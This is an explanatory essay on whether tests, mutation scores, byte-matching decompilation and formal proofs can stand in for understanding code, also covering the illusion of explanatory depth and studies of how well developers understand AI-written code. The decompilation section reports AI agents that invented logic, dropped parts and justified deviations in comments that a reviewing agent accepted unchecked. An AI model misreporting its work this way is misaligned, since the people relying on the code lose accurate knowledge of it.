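| 5 kg | £10.00 | £10.00 | Yes |
| 10 kg | £20.00 | £20.00 | Yes |
| 10.5 kg | £18.90 | £21.00 | No |
| 11 kg | £19.80 | £19.80 | Yes |
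| 20 kg | £36.00 | £36.00 | Yes |

A customer who orders 10.5 kg no longer gets the discount. Each test checks the price at only one quantity, so the four tests don't determine how price depends on quantity. Many different rules give the right price at all four points, just as the doctored spring formula gave the right force at 0, 5 and 10 cm.

*Empirical characterization testing* (2025), a blog post, treats tests written after the code as scientific evidence, in that looking for failing tests and not finding any corroborates the hypothesis that the software works. The strength of this evidence depends on where the programmers looked. If the old program still runs, they can look in many more places by giving both versions the same random orders and comparing the prices. With orders spread evenly between 0 and 20 kg, one in twenty falls in the gap between 10 and 11 kg, so the chance that 100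 orders all miss it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But if the programmers generate only whole numbers of kilograms, they could compare a million orders without finding the difference.

### Mutation testing

A test is worthless if nothing can make it fail. *Characterising song recommendations* (2025) guards against this by deliberately breaking the code, checking that the new test fails, and then restoring the code. In mutation testing, a tool automates this by making many small changes to the code, called mutations, and running the tests on each altered version. The mutation score is the share of mutations that make at least one test fail.

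For the rule "more than 10 kg", a tool might try these six:

| Mutated rule | Tests at 5 and 20 kg | Tests at 5, 10, 11 and 20 kg |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 kg | Pass | Fail |
| Less than 10 kg | Fail | Fail |
| More than 9 kg | Pass | Fail |
| More than 11 kg | Pass | Fail |
| Always discount | Fail | Fail |
| Never discount | Fail | Fail |
| **Mutation score** | **50%** | **100%** |

The score is useful here. With only two tests, three mutations survive, all involving orders near 10 kg, so the programmers know to add tests there.

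Yet the four tests score 100% and still miss the faulty rewrite. The rewrite changes "more than" to "at least" and 10 to 11. Either change alone makes a test fail, but together they cancel out for every whole number. The two changes interact, and mutation tools usually make only one change at a time. Supporters of these tools assume that tests able to catch simple faults will also catch most complicated ones, which they call the coupling effect. That may well be true, although this fault is an exception.

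A surviving mutation doesn't always mean that a test is missing, either. If the shop sells grain only in whole kilograms, "at least 11" and "more than 10" give the same result for every valid order. To know whether a test is missing, someone has to know what customers can order.

Each mutation is an intervention on the code, and the outcome is whether a test fails. A mutation score measures how sensitive the tests are to code changes. A high score doesn't show that the recorded prices are right, or that the tests check everything that matters. If the rewrite had made the program a thousand times slower, tests that checked only prices would still have passed.

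### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of US stock trading, sent millions of stock orders by mistake. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened, and Knight accepted it without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's routing program, SMARS, took a customer's "parent" order and sent one or more "child" orders to the market to fill it. An old feature called Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once it had filled the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, programmers moved the counting step to an earlier point in SMARS and didn't retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending child orders indefinitely if anything activated it.

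In 2012, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. But a technician didn't copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg. SMARS sent millions of child orders for 212 parent orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million.

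Meanwhile, Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The flag's effect depended on which code was on the server. The old code had been harmless only as long as no order carried the flag, and now orders did. Undoing the latest change is often sensible because it returns a system to a state that used to work, but in this case removing the new code did not restore that state. Anyone who knew what the flag would do on a server without the new code would have known not to remove that code.

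A characterization test of Power Peg might have prevented the loss, but better tests of the new code would not have, since that code worked. If someone had written a test recording that Power Peg stopped after filling an order, it would have failed in 2005, when the programmers moved the counting step. The SEC also says that retesting could have revealed the fault then. But people rarely test code they believe nobody will run again, and Knight, like the engineers of Ariane 501, had kept code that no longer served any purpose.

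Starting at 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". These emails had not been set up as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

### Handing the code back to AI

Knight's programmers had at least written Power Peg themselves. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build AI agents for software engineering and surveyed another 80. Most of the interviewees also use such agents in their own work. One said that a week's changes used to come to a few hundred lines but now came to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them.

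When teams can't follow their code, some hand it back to an AI agent. The agent diagnoses and fixes bugs as they appear, and the team reruns its regression tests, which check that whatever used to work still does. Only 53.9% of the survey's respondents rated this effective, the lowest figure for any of the twelve practices in the study, while 83.5% approved of having agents stop and ask a person when they lack necessary knowledge. These ratings are opinions, not measured results, and the respondents build agents professionally, so if anything they are probably optimistic about leaving maintenance to AI.

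The safety of a change then depends on the tests. An agent can follow Feathers's recipe quickly, because copying the program's output into a test doesn't require judging whether the output is right. This is useful for old code whose behavior people have relied on for years. But if an agent wrote the code an hour ago, nobody relies on its behavior yet, and the recipe would turn the agent's mistakes into expected results. Lyu and colleagues report a related problem in how teams evaluate the agents they build. The teams treat existing tests as the standard of correctness simply because they exist, even when the tests are out of date or reject a better solution.

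One interviewee wanted to go further and stop maintaining the code. The team would keep the specifications, tests and constraints, and have AI rewrite the program whenever it needed to change. Lyu and colleagues call this regenerative software, and 67.1% of respondents rated it effective. People would no longer have to untangle old code, but each new version could differ from the last in any way the specifications and tests allowed. If the shop kept only its four tests, the customer who orders 10.5 kg might gain or lose the discount with each rewrite. A written rule of "more than 10 kg, including fractions" would prevent that, but somebody would have to know the rule and think to mention fractions.

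### Rebuilding a program byte for byte

Hobbyists who rebuild old video games have a much stricter check. They practise decompilation, which means working back from a finished program to readable source code. In *matching* decompilation, the new source code must produce exactly the same bytes as the original when compiled with the original tools. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that this suits AI agents because they can test their own work for hours against a clear pass or fail. Progress has been so fast that one community of hobbyists closed down, as Koebler reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026). In many of the recent successes, though, the agents finished projects on which volunteers had already spent five or six years.

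Two programs with the same bytes behave alike on the same machine for every input, including inputs that nobody thought to test. In the shop's program, "more than 10" and "at least 11" would compile to different bytes if the program stored quantities as decimals. If it stored only whole numbers, a compiler might well produce the same bytes for both.

A project to rebuild a first-person shooter, described in *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026), shows what can happen without such a check. It began with three AI agents that reconstructed the code and a fourth that reviewed it. After a month, they had covered about 80% of the game. The game launched, showed its menu and loaded maps, and the code was very readable.

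It was also wrong in many places. The agents had invented some logic and left out parts they considered unnecessary. They had replaced simple settings in memory with a lookup system that was orders of magnitude slower. The reviewing agent could check the code against the original game, but when a worker agent's comment justified a difference, the reviewer tended to accept the comment without checking. Heumann blamed the lack of an objective definition of "correct" and concluded that the agents needed an automatic test of whether each function matched the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* names the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* and reports that 83% of the functions were identical to the original by October 2026.

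Heumann's first month suggests that AI has made old code easier to reproduce but not necessarily easier to understand, since a person who read that clear but faulty source would have learned false things about the game. This conclusion is narrower than TechSpot's, which is that AI has sharply reduced the effort of understanding old code wherever something can check the work.

The check also helps little once people want the program to do something new. If a programmer fixes a bug in a matched function, the bytes no longer match, so the check fails just as it would if the programmer had added a bug. Heumann's team originally wanted to fix bugs and port the game to other systems, but put this off until they had reconstructed the original behaviour. Businesses that replace old software can use a looser version of the method, in which they compare the outputs of the old and new programs. TechSpot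 mentions banks' batch jobs as an example. This comparison covers only the inputs somebody runs, so it has the same problem as the 10.5 kg order.

### Proving something about every input

A mathematical proof can cover every input without requiring the program to stay the same. In formal verification, someone states a property of a program precisely and writes a proof that a small, trusted program can check. This used to be too slow for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

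Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. In some cases it first had to fix bugs, including some that had escaped detection for years. The work began from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 such test programs will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs cover every input smaller than 64 MB, whereas a fuzz test could run for centuries and try only a tiny fraction of those inputs.

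The proofs are about the compiled programs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But they depend on mathematical models of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, and a mistake in either model could make a proof worthless. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) welcomes the project but argues that people should say which properties of software they have verified instead of calling it "formally verified".

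The discount shows why this matters. Neither version of the shop's code crashes, so a proof like Anthropic's would succeed for both. To find the fault, the programmers would have to state something stronger, such as:

for every quantity q, new_price(q) = old_price(q)

No valid proof of this exists, because it is false at q = 10.5. But if q is a whole number in the programmers' model, the statement is true and a proof checker will accept a proof of it. The proof would be correct, but the customer would still lose the discount. Tolmach and Klaus write in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification.

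Checking the definitions and the statements to be proved is now a large part of the work. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that preparing the definitions and statements was harder than proving the statements, and was the main human bottleneck. People had to read every line of both, and spent most of their time revising Claude's definitions until they were clear enough to read. In October 2025, Succinct had announced that it was working with another firm to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. Gunton (2026) explains in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the verification established strong security properties, but only for certain parts of the system.

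Proofs also need maintenance. In *libshrincs* (2026), a cryptographic library with a machine-checked security proof, changing the code may mean updating one proof, and changing the specification may mean updating two. This can be useful, because a proof that no longer works alerts the programmer that the change may have broken something. But if the change was meant to alter the property being proved, someone has to decide what the new property should be.

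### Can checking replace understanding?

The case for relying on checks is strong. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and would prefer the proven code to handwritten code. It doesn't matter if the AI makes things up while looking for a proof, because the checker will reject invalid proofs. Human reviewers miss bugs even in code they understand, and they can't read 20,000 lines a week. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, attributes the new interest in verification partly to the gap that AI agents leave in people's understanding of their programs.

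One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees compared AI to compilers. Programmers once distrusted compilers and checked the machine code they produced, but most eventually stopped. The comparison is encouraging, but a programmer who uses a compiler has written down what the program should do in every case. Someone who asks an agent for "a discount on large orders" leaves most cases for the agent to decide. A check can replace reading the agent's code only if it covers those cases too.

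Changing code safely without understanding it is easiest when the new program should behave exactly like the old one, since the old program supplies the right answer for every case. Someone could translate a program into another language this way without understanding how it works. It is also fairly easy when the goal is a property that is simple to state and clearly desirable, such as never crashing. It is hardest when people want the behaviour to change, because they then have to say which differences they want and which they don't. Wayne, who teaches TLA+, a language for checking designs, points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026) that people need to have a property before they can verify it, and that TLA+ can't express some properties.

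Checks can remove much of the need to know how code works, but people still have to know what it should do and what other systems and customers rely on, which can be far less to learn. Knight could have protected itself with a rule that SMARS must never trade more shares than its customers ordered, and someone could have written that rule without knowing about Power Peg. The SEC noted that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, and no procedure for halting the program when it malfunctioned. An automatic halt could have stopped the losses early, but before restarting SMARS with the old code, Knight's staff would still have needed to know what the flag did in that code.

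## How well do people judge their own understanding of devices?

Knight's staff presumably thought they knew what removing the new code would do. Nobody can investigate everything before acting, so people need some way to decide when they know enough. Ylikoski, following the psychologist Frank Keil, suggests that people often use the feeling of having understood to decide this. The feeling gives them the confidence to try things and stops them from studying one thing forever. But people can feel they understand something when they don't, and psychologists have tried to measure how often that happens, mostly with household devices.

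### Rating, explaining and rating again

In the best-known experiments, published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Keil found that people think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Project Syndicate's *Is Ignorance Bliss?* compares a 7 to a perfectly detailed mental blueprint and a 1 to a vague image. According to Ylikoski and *Understanding, fast and shallow*, the participants then:

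1. rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers;
2. wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of them work, and rated their original knowledge again;
3. answered a question that required knowing how the thing works, and rated their original knowledge again;
4. read a short expert explanation, and rated their original knowledge one last time.

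Across several studies, ratings fell sharply as people went through these steps, and many were shocked by how little they knew. They were much better at judging their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, procedures such as cooking pasta, and the plots of films. Psychologists disagree about whether people are overconfident in general, but general overconfidence wouldn't explain Rozenblit and Keil's result, since it should have affected judgments about film plots as much as judgments about zippers.

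The questions in the third step are close to what-if questions. For example, an experimenter might ask how to pick a cylinder lock. To answer, people have to work out what would happen to the pins inside if someone lifted them with a wire instead of a key. Ratings fell after these questions, as well as after people tried to explain a mechanism. But the explanation always came first, so we can't tell how much the questions would have lowered the ratings on their own.

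### Drawing a bicycle

For their main result, Rozenblit and Keil compared people's ratings with the same people's later ratings. In a 2006 study, Rebecca Lawson compared ratings with what people actually knew about bicycles. Participants rated their knowledge from 1 to 7, then added the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame to a sketch of a bicycle. They also picked the usual position of each part from four pictures. In the drawings, Lawson counted only mistakes that would seriously impair a real bicycle. A common mistake was to run the chain around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered.

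| Participants | Number | Average rating beforehand | Made a drawing error | Chose a wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people who rarely or never cycled | 81 | 4.6 | 44% | 40% |
| Similar people, told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 4.2 | 60% | 55% |
| Cycling enthusiasts | 68 | 5.4 | 9% | 13% |

People made nearly as many mistakes with the pictures as with their own drawings, so poor drawing skills were not the main problem. Telling people what the test was about did not help. Lawson attributes most of the higher error rate in the second group to its larger share of women, who made more errors than men in all three experiments. Nearly all the people who rarely or never cycled had once learned to ride.

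Within each group, people who rated themselves higher tended to make fewer errors, but the correlations were only about -0.35 to -0.43, so ratings accounted for just 12 to 18% of the variation in errors. In the first two groups, about half the participants made a serious mistake on the test, yet the average rating afterwards was only 0.1 or 0.2 points lower. People can fail a test of their understanding without noticing, especially if nobody shows them the right answer.

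### Why people overrate themselves

Keil suggested four reasons why people overestimate how well they understand devices, which Ylikoski summarises. One is that people confuse what they know with what they could work out by looking. Someone looking at a bicycle can see where the chain goes, so they may not realise how little of its path they remember. This can't be the whole explanation, because some people still made mistakes when Lawson tested them beside a real bicycle.

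People may also mistake knowing what a part does for knowing how it works. A driver who knows that the brakes slow the car may feel that they understand the brakes until someone asks what the brake lines and pads do and they can't say.

The other two causes are that people can't easily tell when an explanation is complete, which makes it hard to test themselves, and that they rarely have to explain how devices work. These could help explain why people rate their knowledge of facts and procedures more accurately. Someone who tries to name a capital city either comes up with a name or doesn't, and someone who cooks pasta soon finds out whether it turned out right.

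People may also mistake access to knowledge for knowledge of their own. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, attribute this idea to Nathaniel Rabb, Philip Fernbach and Steven Sloman, and give the example of carrying a phone with an internet connection. An engineer might feel that they understand a pump because a colleague in the next office does. If understanding can belong to a group, as Kuorikoski and Ylikoski hold, the engineer may be wrong about their own understanding but right about the team's. However, Ylikoski points out that people can't tell what others know from their own feeling of understanding. The engineer would feel just as confident if the colleague were only pretending to understand the pump.

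Ylikoski hypothesizes that scientists have the same illusion, though Keil's experiments were on ordinary people. Scientists can't compare their explanations with an expert's answer, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants could, and journals give them detailed rules for presenting data and methods but none for presenting explanations.

### What does the fall in ratings show?

This fall in ratings is easy to reproduce. Meyers and colleagues asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one, and then rate all six again. Ratings of the explained device fell, as they had in 2002, but so did ratings of the five devices they had not explained. Across three experiments, the effect extended even to unrelated subjects. For example, after trying to explain how a zipper works, people said they knew less about how snow forms.

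This finding fits poorly with the usual interpretation, that explaining something reveals the gaps in one's knowledge of it. Struggling to explain a zipper would not reveal a gap in someone's knowledge of snow, but it may make them more modest about their knowledge in general.

Ratings may also fall simply because people give them twice. Self-ratings often start high and then drop without any intervention, and some people may take a second request as a hint that they exaggerated. In their second and third experiments, Meyers and colleagues therefore added a control group that copied out a text instead of explaining anything. They concluded that explaining lowers ratings of other things too. If so, the size of the fall is a poor measure of how badly someone had misjudged their understanding of a particular device. Only a test like Lawson's can show whether the first or second rating was more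 accurate.

Other critics doubt that the two ratings are about the same thing. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, objected that people's first ratings concern a device's function, not its physical mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a Bluetooth speaker. If they ask "How does this work?", they want to know which buttons to press, not to hear about short-range radio waves. People in an experiment may likewise answer the easier question of how well they know how to use the device. Their first rating might then be accurate for that question, even though the experimenter meant to ask about the mechanism.

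Rozenblit and Keil tried to prevent this by teaching people what each point on the scale meant. But the second paper's finding that mentioning mechanisms lowers people's ratings suggests that they don't reliably think about mechanisms unless somebody prompts them.

The coarser kind of understanding may also be worth having. *Running on Empty?*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, accepts that people know very little about mechanisms. But it argues that even young children have a sense of causal patterns at a much higher level, which they combine with ways of judging which experts and explanations to trust.

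### Explaining badly and predicting well

The standard test asks for a mechanism, so it is closer to the mechanists' idea of understanding than to the interventionists'. A tenant may know that turning up the thermostat warms the room on a mild day and that opening a window cools it, but have no idea how a thermostat senses temperature. The tenant would do badly in Rozenblit and Keil's experiment, yet could predict the result of almost every change they are likely to make. Ylikoski allows that people may be able to control or predict a thing without being able to put their knowledge into words, though he thinks scientific understanding also requires being able to put it into words.

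However, if a mechanism is a set of finer dependences, someone who can't describe it usually can't answer some what-if questions. Lawson's participants who drew the chain around both wheels surely knew that pushing the pedals moves a bicycle forward, but they apparently did not foresee what would happen if somebody built the bicycle they had drawn and tried to turn a corner. Some could probably have worked it out, since one said afterwards that they had not thought long enough about the front wheel turning.

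These experiments don't show how often people who can't explain a device can still predict the effects of changing it. Lawson tested whether people knew where the parts go, and Meyers and colleagues compared ratings. Rozenblit and Keil came closest by asking people both to explain a device and to answer a diagnostic question, but their well-known result is the fall in ratings, not a comparison of performance on the two tasks. A direct test would ask the same people to predict the results of several changes to a device, rate their confidence in each prediction, and separately explain the mechanism. If their confidence matched the accuracy of their predictions but not the quality of their explanations, the critics would be right that people had been rating a real but coarser understanding.

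Even then, an engineer could not tell from a high rating which changes it covered. The tenant's confidence comes from experience on mild days, and they could not tell from that feeling that turning up the thermostat does nothing when it is -5 °C outside.

### Explanations of AI systems

Researchers on explainable AI try to show people why a model gave a particular answer. They can easily test people's understanding by asking them to predict what the model will do with a new input, then running the model. In an early study from 2021, described in *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), Michael Chromik and colleagues found that people who had read such explanations felt they understood a model but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

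Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, measured how predictable 200 people found a simple program and how well they could predict its answers. The program judges whether a restaurant review is positive by adding up a score for each word. It makes systematic mistakes, such as classifying "There are better restaurants..." as positive. Participants saw 20 examples, half of which the program had got wrong. They then predicted its answers to new sentences, such as "I expected it to be better", and rated their agreement with six statements, such as "The system behaves in a predictable manner."

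Some participants also saw which words had mattered most, either as a heatmap over the sentence or as a bar chart. Others saw no explanation and used a version of the program with random noise added to the word scores.

| Change | Effect on how predictable the program felt | Effect on correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap instead of bar chart | Felt more predictable | No significant effect |
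| Random noise in the word scores | No significant effect | Fewer correct |

The heatmap contained the same information as the bar chart, so it gave people no good reason to feel more confident. The noise was a reason to feel less confident, and two example sentences appeared twice so that people could notice if the program changed its answer. Overall, how predictable people found the program had a correlation of only 0.05 with how well they predicted its answers.

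Schuff and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allowed for other factors, such as how much people trusted the program and how long they took. In that model, people who found the program more predictable made somewhat better predictions, while people who trusted it more made worse ones. This suggests that people's sense of how predictable a program is carries some information about how well they can predict it. But a manager who asks people how confident they are gets only the raw rating, which was almost useless in this study.

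The experiment is weaker evidence that explanations can't help. Only 25 people saw each kind of display, or 50 if we combine the static and interactive versions, so a small benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. Both kinds also showed how much each word mattered but not whether it made the answer more positive or more negative, which people need to know to predict what deleting the word would do. Other studies that Schuff and colleagues review had mixed results. In one, explanations helped people judge whether a program's stock price predictions were right, while in others they made people more willing to accept wrong answers.

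In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people saw charts meant to explain a model's predictions, with and without a written explanation from a language model that can read images. The written explanation raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26 points. Trust rose by 0.42 points among participants with at least a master's degree, more than twice as much as among the others, so education did not make people more cautious.

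Some of that gain in understanding may be real, since a clear text can help people read a confusing chart. But these are self-ratings, which can be misleading. Schuff and colleagues describe a study by Louis Deslauriers and others in which students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt they had learned less, apparently because they mistook the extra effort for a lack of progress. A fluent explanation from an AI model could have the opposite effect and make people feel they have learned more than they have.

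*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will grow as answers become easier to get, partly because people may mistake shallow explanations for deep ones. This is plausible, but it is only a forecast. Readers of an AI-written explanation can check themselves much as Schuff and colleagues checked their participants, by writing down what they expect the system to do in a case the explanation didn't mention and then running that case. Developers can do the same with AI-written code by predicting what a change will do before they make it.

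## How well do developers understand code that AI wrote for them?

Some developers now write very little of the code whose behaviour they have to predict. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. According to Infobae's report on the filing, each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Even an engineer who reads code much faster than they used to write it would struggle to read that much. Most companies have probably not gone this far.

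Teams that rely on AI-written code may build up comprehension debt, the gap between what a team understands of its code and what it needs to understand to maintain it. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, credits the term to Jason Gorman, who introduced it in 2025. Like technical debt, it saves time now but creates more work later. However, nobody can find it by inspecting the code, which may be tidy and pass all its tests. Its size also depends on what the team wants to do. A team might know enough to change the colour of a button but not enough to replace the database behind it.

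To measure this debt, researchers would need to know how much developers understand and how much they need to understand. Experiments so far have measured only the first, usually by comparing people who had AI help with people who did not.

### Finding planted mistakes

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested how well people understood code they had just produced. Their 35 participants included students, academics and professional developers. Each had three small Java tasks, such as calculating an invoice. They wrote one program themselves, produced another with help from an AI chat, and only read the description of the third. This crossover design, in which every participant works under every condition, largely cancels out differences between people.

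Nobody had told the participants that their understanding would be tested. Once their programs had passed a set of tests, the experimenter planted four mutations in each program, and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. A mutation might turn a plus into a minus or reverse a condition. The participants then had to find the mutations by reading the code.

| | Self-written code | Code produced with the AI chat | Unseen code |
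|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per mutation | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of marked lines that were false alarms | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The times come from a statistical model that adjusts for the tasks, their order and the participants' experience. On every measure, people handled the AI-assisted code much more like their own code than like code they had never seen. People evidently learn something about the code by writing prompts, judging the answers and fitting them together.

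The chat also cut the average programming time from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds, while the search for mutations took only half a minute longer. But people missed 20% of the mutations in the AI-assisted code and 11.5% of those in their own, and dealing with a single missed mistake can easily take longer than the ten minutes or so that the chat saved.

Memory probably explains part of the gap. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the mutations they found in their own programs, but for only 34% of those they found in the AI-assisted ones. Someone who remembers the original can spot a change without working out what it would do. This helps when a colleague or an AI agent alters familiar code, but not when the mistake was there from the start, because the developer remembers the code with the mistake already in it.

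Before the search, 33 participants rated their understanding of both programs they had produced. Eighteen gave the two programs the same rating, 12 rated their own code higher, and three rated the AI-assisted code higher. The ratings were informative, since each extra point on the five-point scale was associated with about 20% less time per mutation. Still, ten participants admitted to checking the AI's code only superficially. One said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

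Each task involved a single method, which is a short, named piece of a program. The chat ran on Qwen3-32B, a small open model, with its reasoning mode switched off. People searched for the mutations in the same session as they programmed, while their own code was still fresh in their minds. A month later they might have forgotten their own code too, which would narrow the gap, but a program too long to read in one sitting might widen it.

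### Questions about new code

Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, in *More Code, Less Understanding?*, found a similar gap with longer tasks. Their 69 participants, 14 of them professional developers, each did one task with any AI tools they liked and another without AI, with up to 75 minutes for each. With AI, the median share of the task completed more than doubled, but the median share of questions participants answered correctly about their code was 87.5%, compared with 100% without AI. The AI-assisted programs did more, so there was more to ask about.

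AI can also affect how well people learn the tools they program with. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had developers build two features with a Python library that was new to them. Some had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution if asked. According to Anthropic's summary, the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers, and all knew that a quiz would follow. The AI users averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors while programming, and may have learned from fixing them. The AI users finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily have been chance.

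*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of AI help by having 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some used a coding agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, the students answered questions about their own programs.

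| Question | Score with the agent | Score with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these named parts does your code contain? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed in a given way? | 74% | 75% |

Students who had used the agent could barely recognise their own code, scoring close to the 50% expected from guessing between two snippets. But they predicted the effects of changes as well as the other students did.

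That last result matters most to someone planning a change, but it may be weak evidence. One question showed the line that displays whose turn it is, along with the name the program uses to find it, and asked what would happen if only the name in the page changed. Anyone who knows how web pages work can see that the display would stop updating, without having seen the rest of the program. Showing the code can't be the whole explanation, because the questions about a snippet's purpose showed the snippet too. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the change questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the website behaves, though not how the code makes it behave that way. Each student answered at most three change questions, and the results are compatible with a true gap of up to about 18 percentage points.

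The students then had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, without the agent. Both groups did about equally well. A statistical analysis suggests that students who had used the agent benefited from starting with more complete programs, but that understanding those programs less cancelled out the benefit.

The students seem to have known when they understood the code less well. Their ratings of their own understanding accounted for about a third of the variation in their scores, roughly twice as much as in Lawson's study of bicycles. Those who used the agent rated their understanding lower but still said they would prefer it to the chatbot for new tasks.

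### Changing larger programs

Developers more often have to change an existing program. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add two features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines. The students added the first without AI and the second with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Their code passed an average of 4.2 of 13 tests without Copilot and 7.2 with it. Their scores on questions about the application went from 52% to 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

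The fixed order makes this result slightly worse than it looks. By the time the students used Copilot, they had already spent up to half an hour in the application and knew what kind of questions to expect, so their scores should have risen. On questions about how the application would behave if someone deleted a block of code, scores fell from 57% to 50%, which was not a significant change either.

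*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 21 students worked on a shopping site with almost 250 files. Eleven tried to add user registration with ChatGPT's help, and six succeeded. The other 10 had only ordinary web resources, and four succeeded. All 21 then tried to add a login feature without outside help. Comprehension scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.59 in the ChatGPT group and 0.62 in the other. Only one person from the ChatGPT group and two from the other completed the login feature.

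In *Echoes of AI* (2025), Markus Borg and colleagues tested what happens when other developers take over AI-assisted code. Developers first added a feature to a Java web application, with or without AI. New developers then extended the programs without AI. The experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professionals. AI cut the median time for the first feature by 30.7%. Developers who inherited AI-assisted code were slightly faster on average than those who inherited code written without AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

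These results look more encouraging than the earlier ones but don't contradict them, because the developers who took over the code in Borg's experiment had not written it. The experiment therefore could not detect whether the original developers understood their code less well after using AI. It suggests that AI-assisted code is no harder for a newcomer to change than other code. A company that regularly hands code to new developers may lose little by using AI, but one that relies on the original developer to remember how the code works may lose more.

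In the experiments with students, many of the questions were about code that existed before the students started. A solution to one of Qiao and colleagues' tasks took about 80 lines, and someone who writes 80 lines by hand may learn a lot about those lines but little about the other 3,700. Both experiments were also small. In Alakmeh and colleagues' experiment, individual scores varied so much that the observed three-point difference is compatible with a true loss of 17 percentage points, as large as the gap in Shen and Tamkin's quiz.

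### Different ways of using AI

People who use the same tool can also differ widely from the average. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the 12 participants who relied on the AI to write or debug most of their code averaged less than 40% on the quiz. Another seven asked it only about concepts, wrote the code themselves, and averaged 65%, about the same as people without AI. Two participants let the AI write the code, then asked it questions until they understood the result. They averaged 86%.

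Qiao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in screen recordings of students using Copilot. Students with higher comprehension scores went back to look at code just after writing or inserting it an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the others. The lower scorers spent about three times as large a share of their time reading Copilot's responses.

Alakmeh and colleagues sorted their participants by how much they depended on AI. Eight were "AI-steered", meaning they needed AI to understand the system or plan the change. Four of the five AI-steered students who had ChatGPT for the first task completed it, but none of the eight completed the second. Their comprehension scores averaged 0.36, about half the average for everyone else. Part of this gap comes from the sorting itself, because the researchers based it partly on participants' diagrams of the system, which also counted towards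 the comprehension scores. The AI-steered students did not overestimate their abilities. On average, they rated their confidence about making a similar change at 1.9 out of 5.

None of these researchers assigned people to a way of using AI, so we can't tell whether asking questions improves understanding or whether people who understand more ask better questions. An experimenter could find out by randomly choosing which developers must explain each piece of AI-written code before accepting it.

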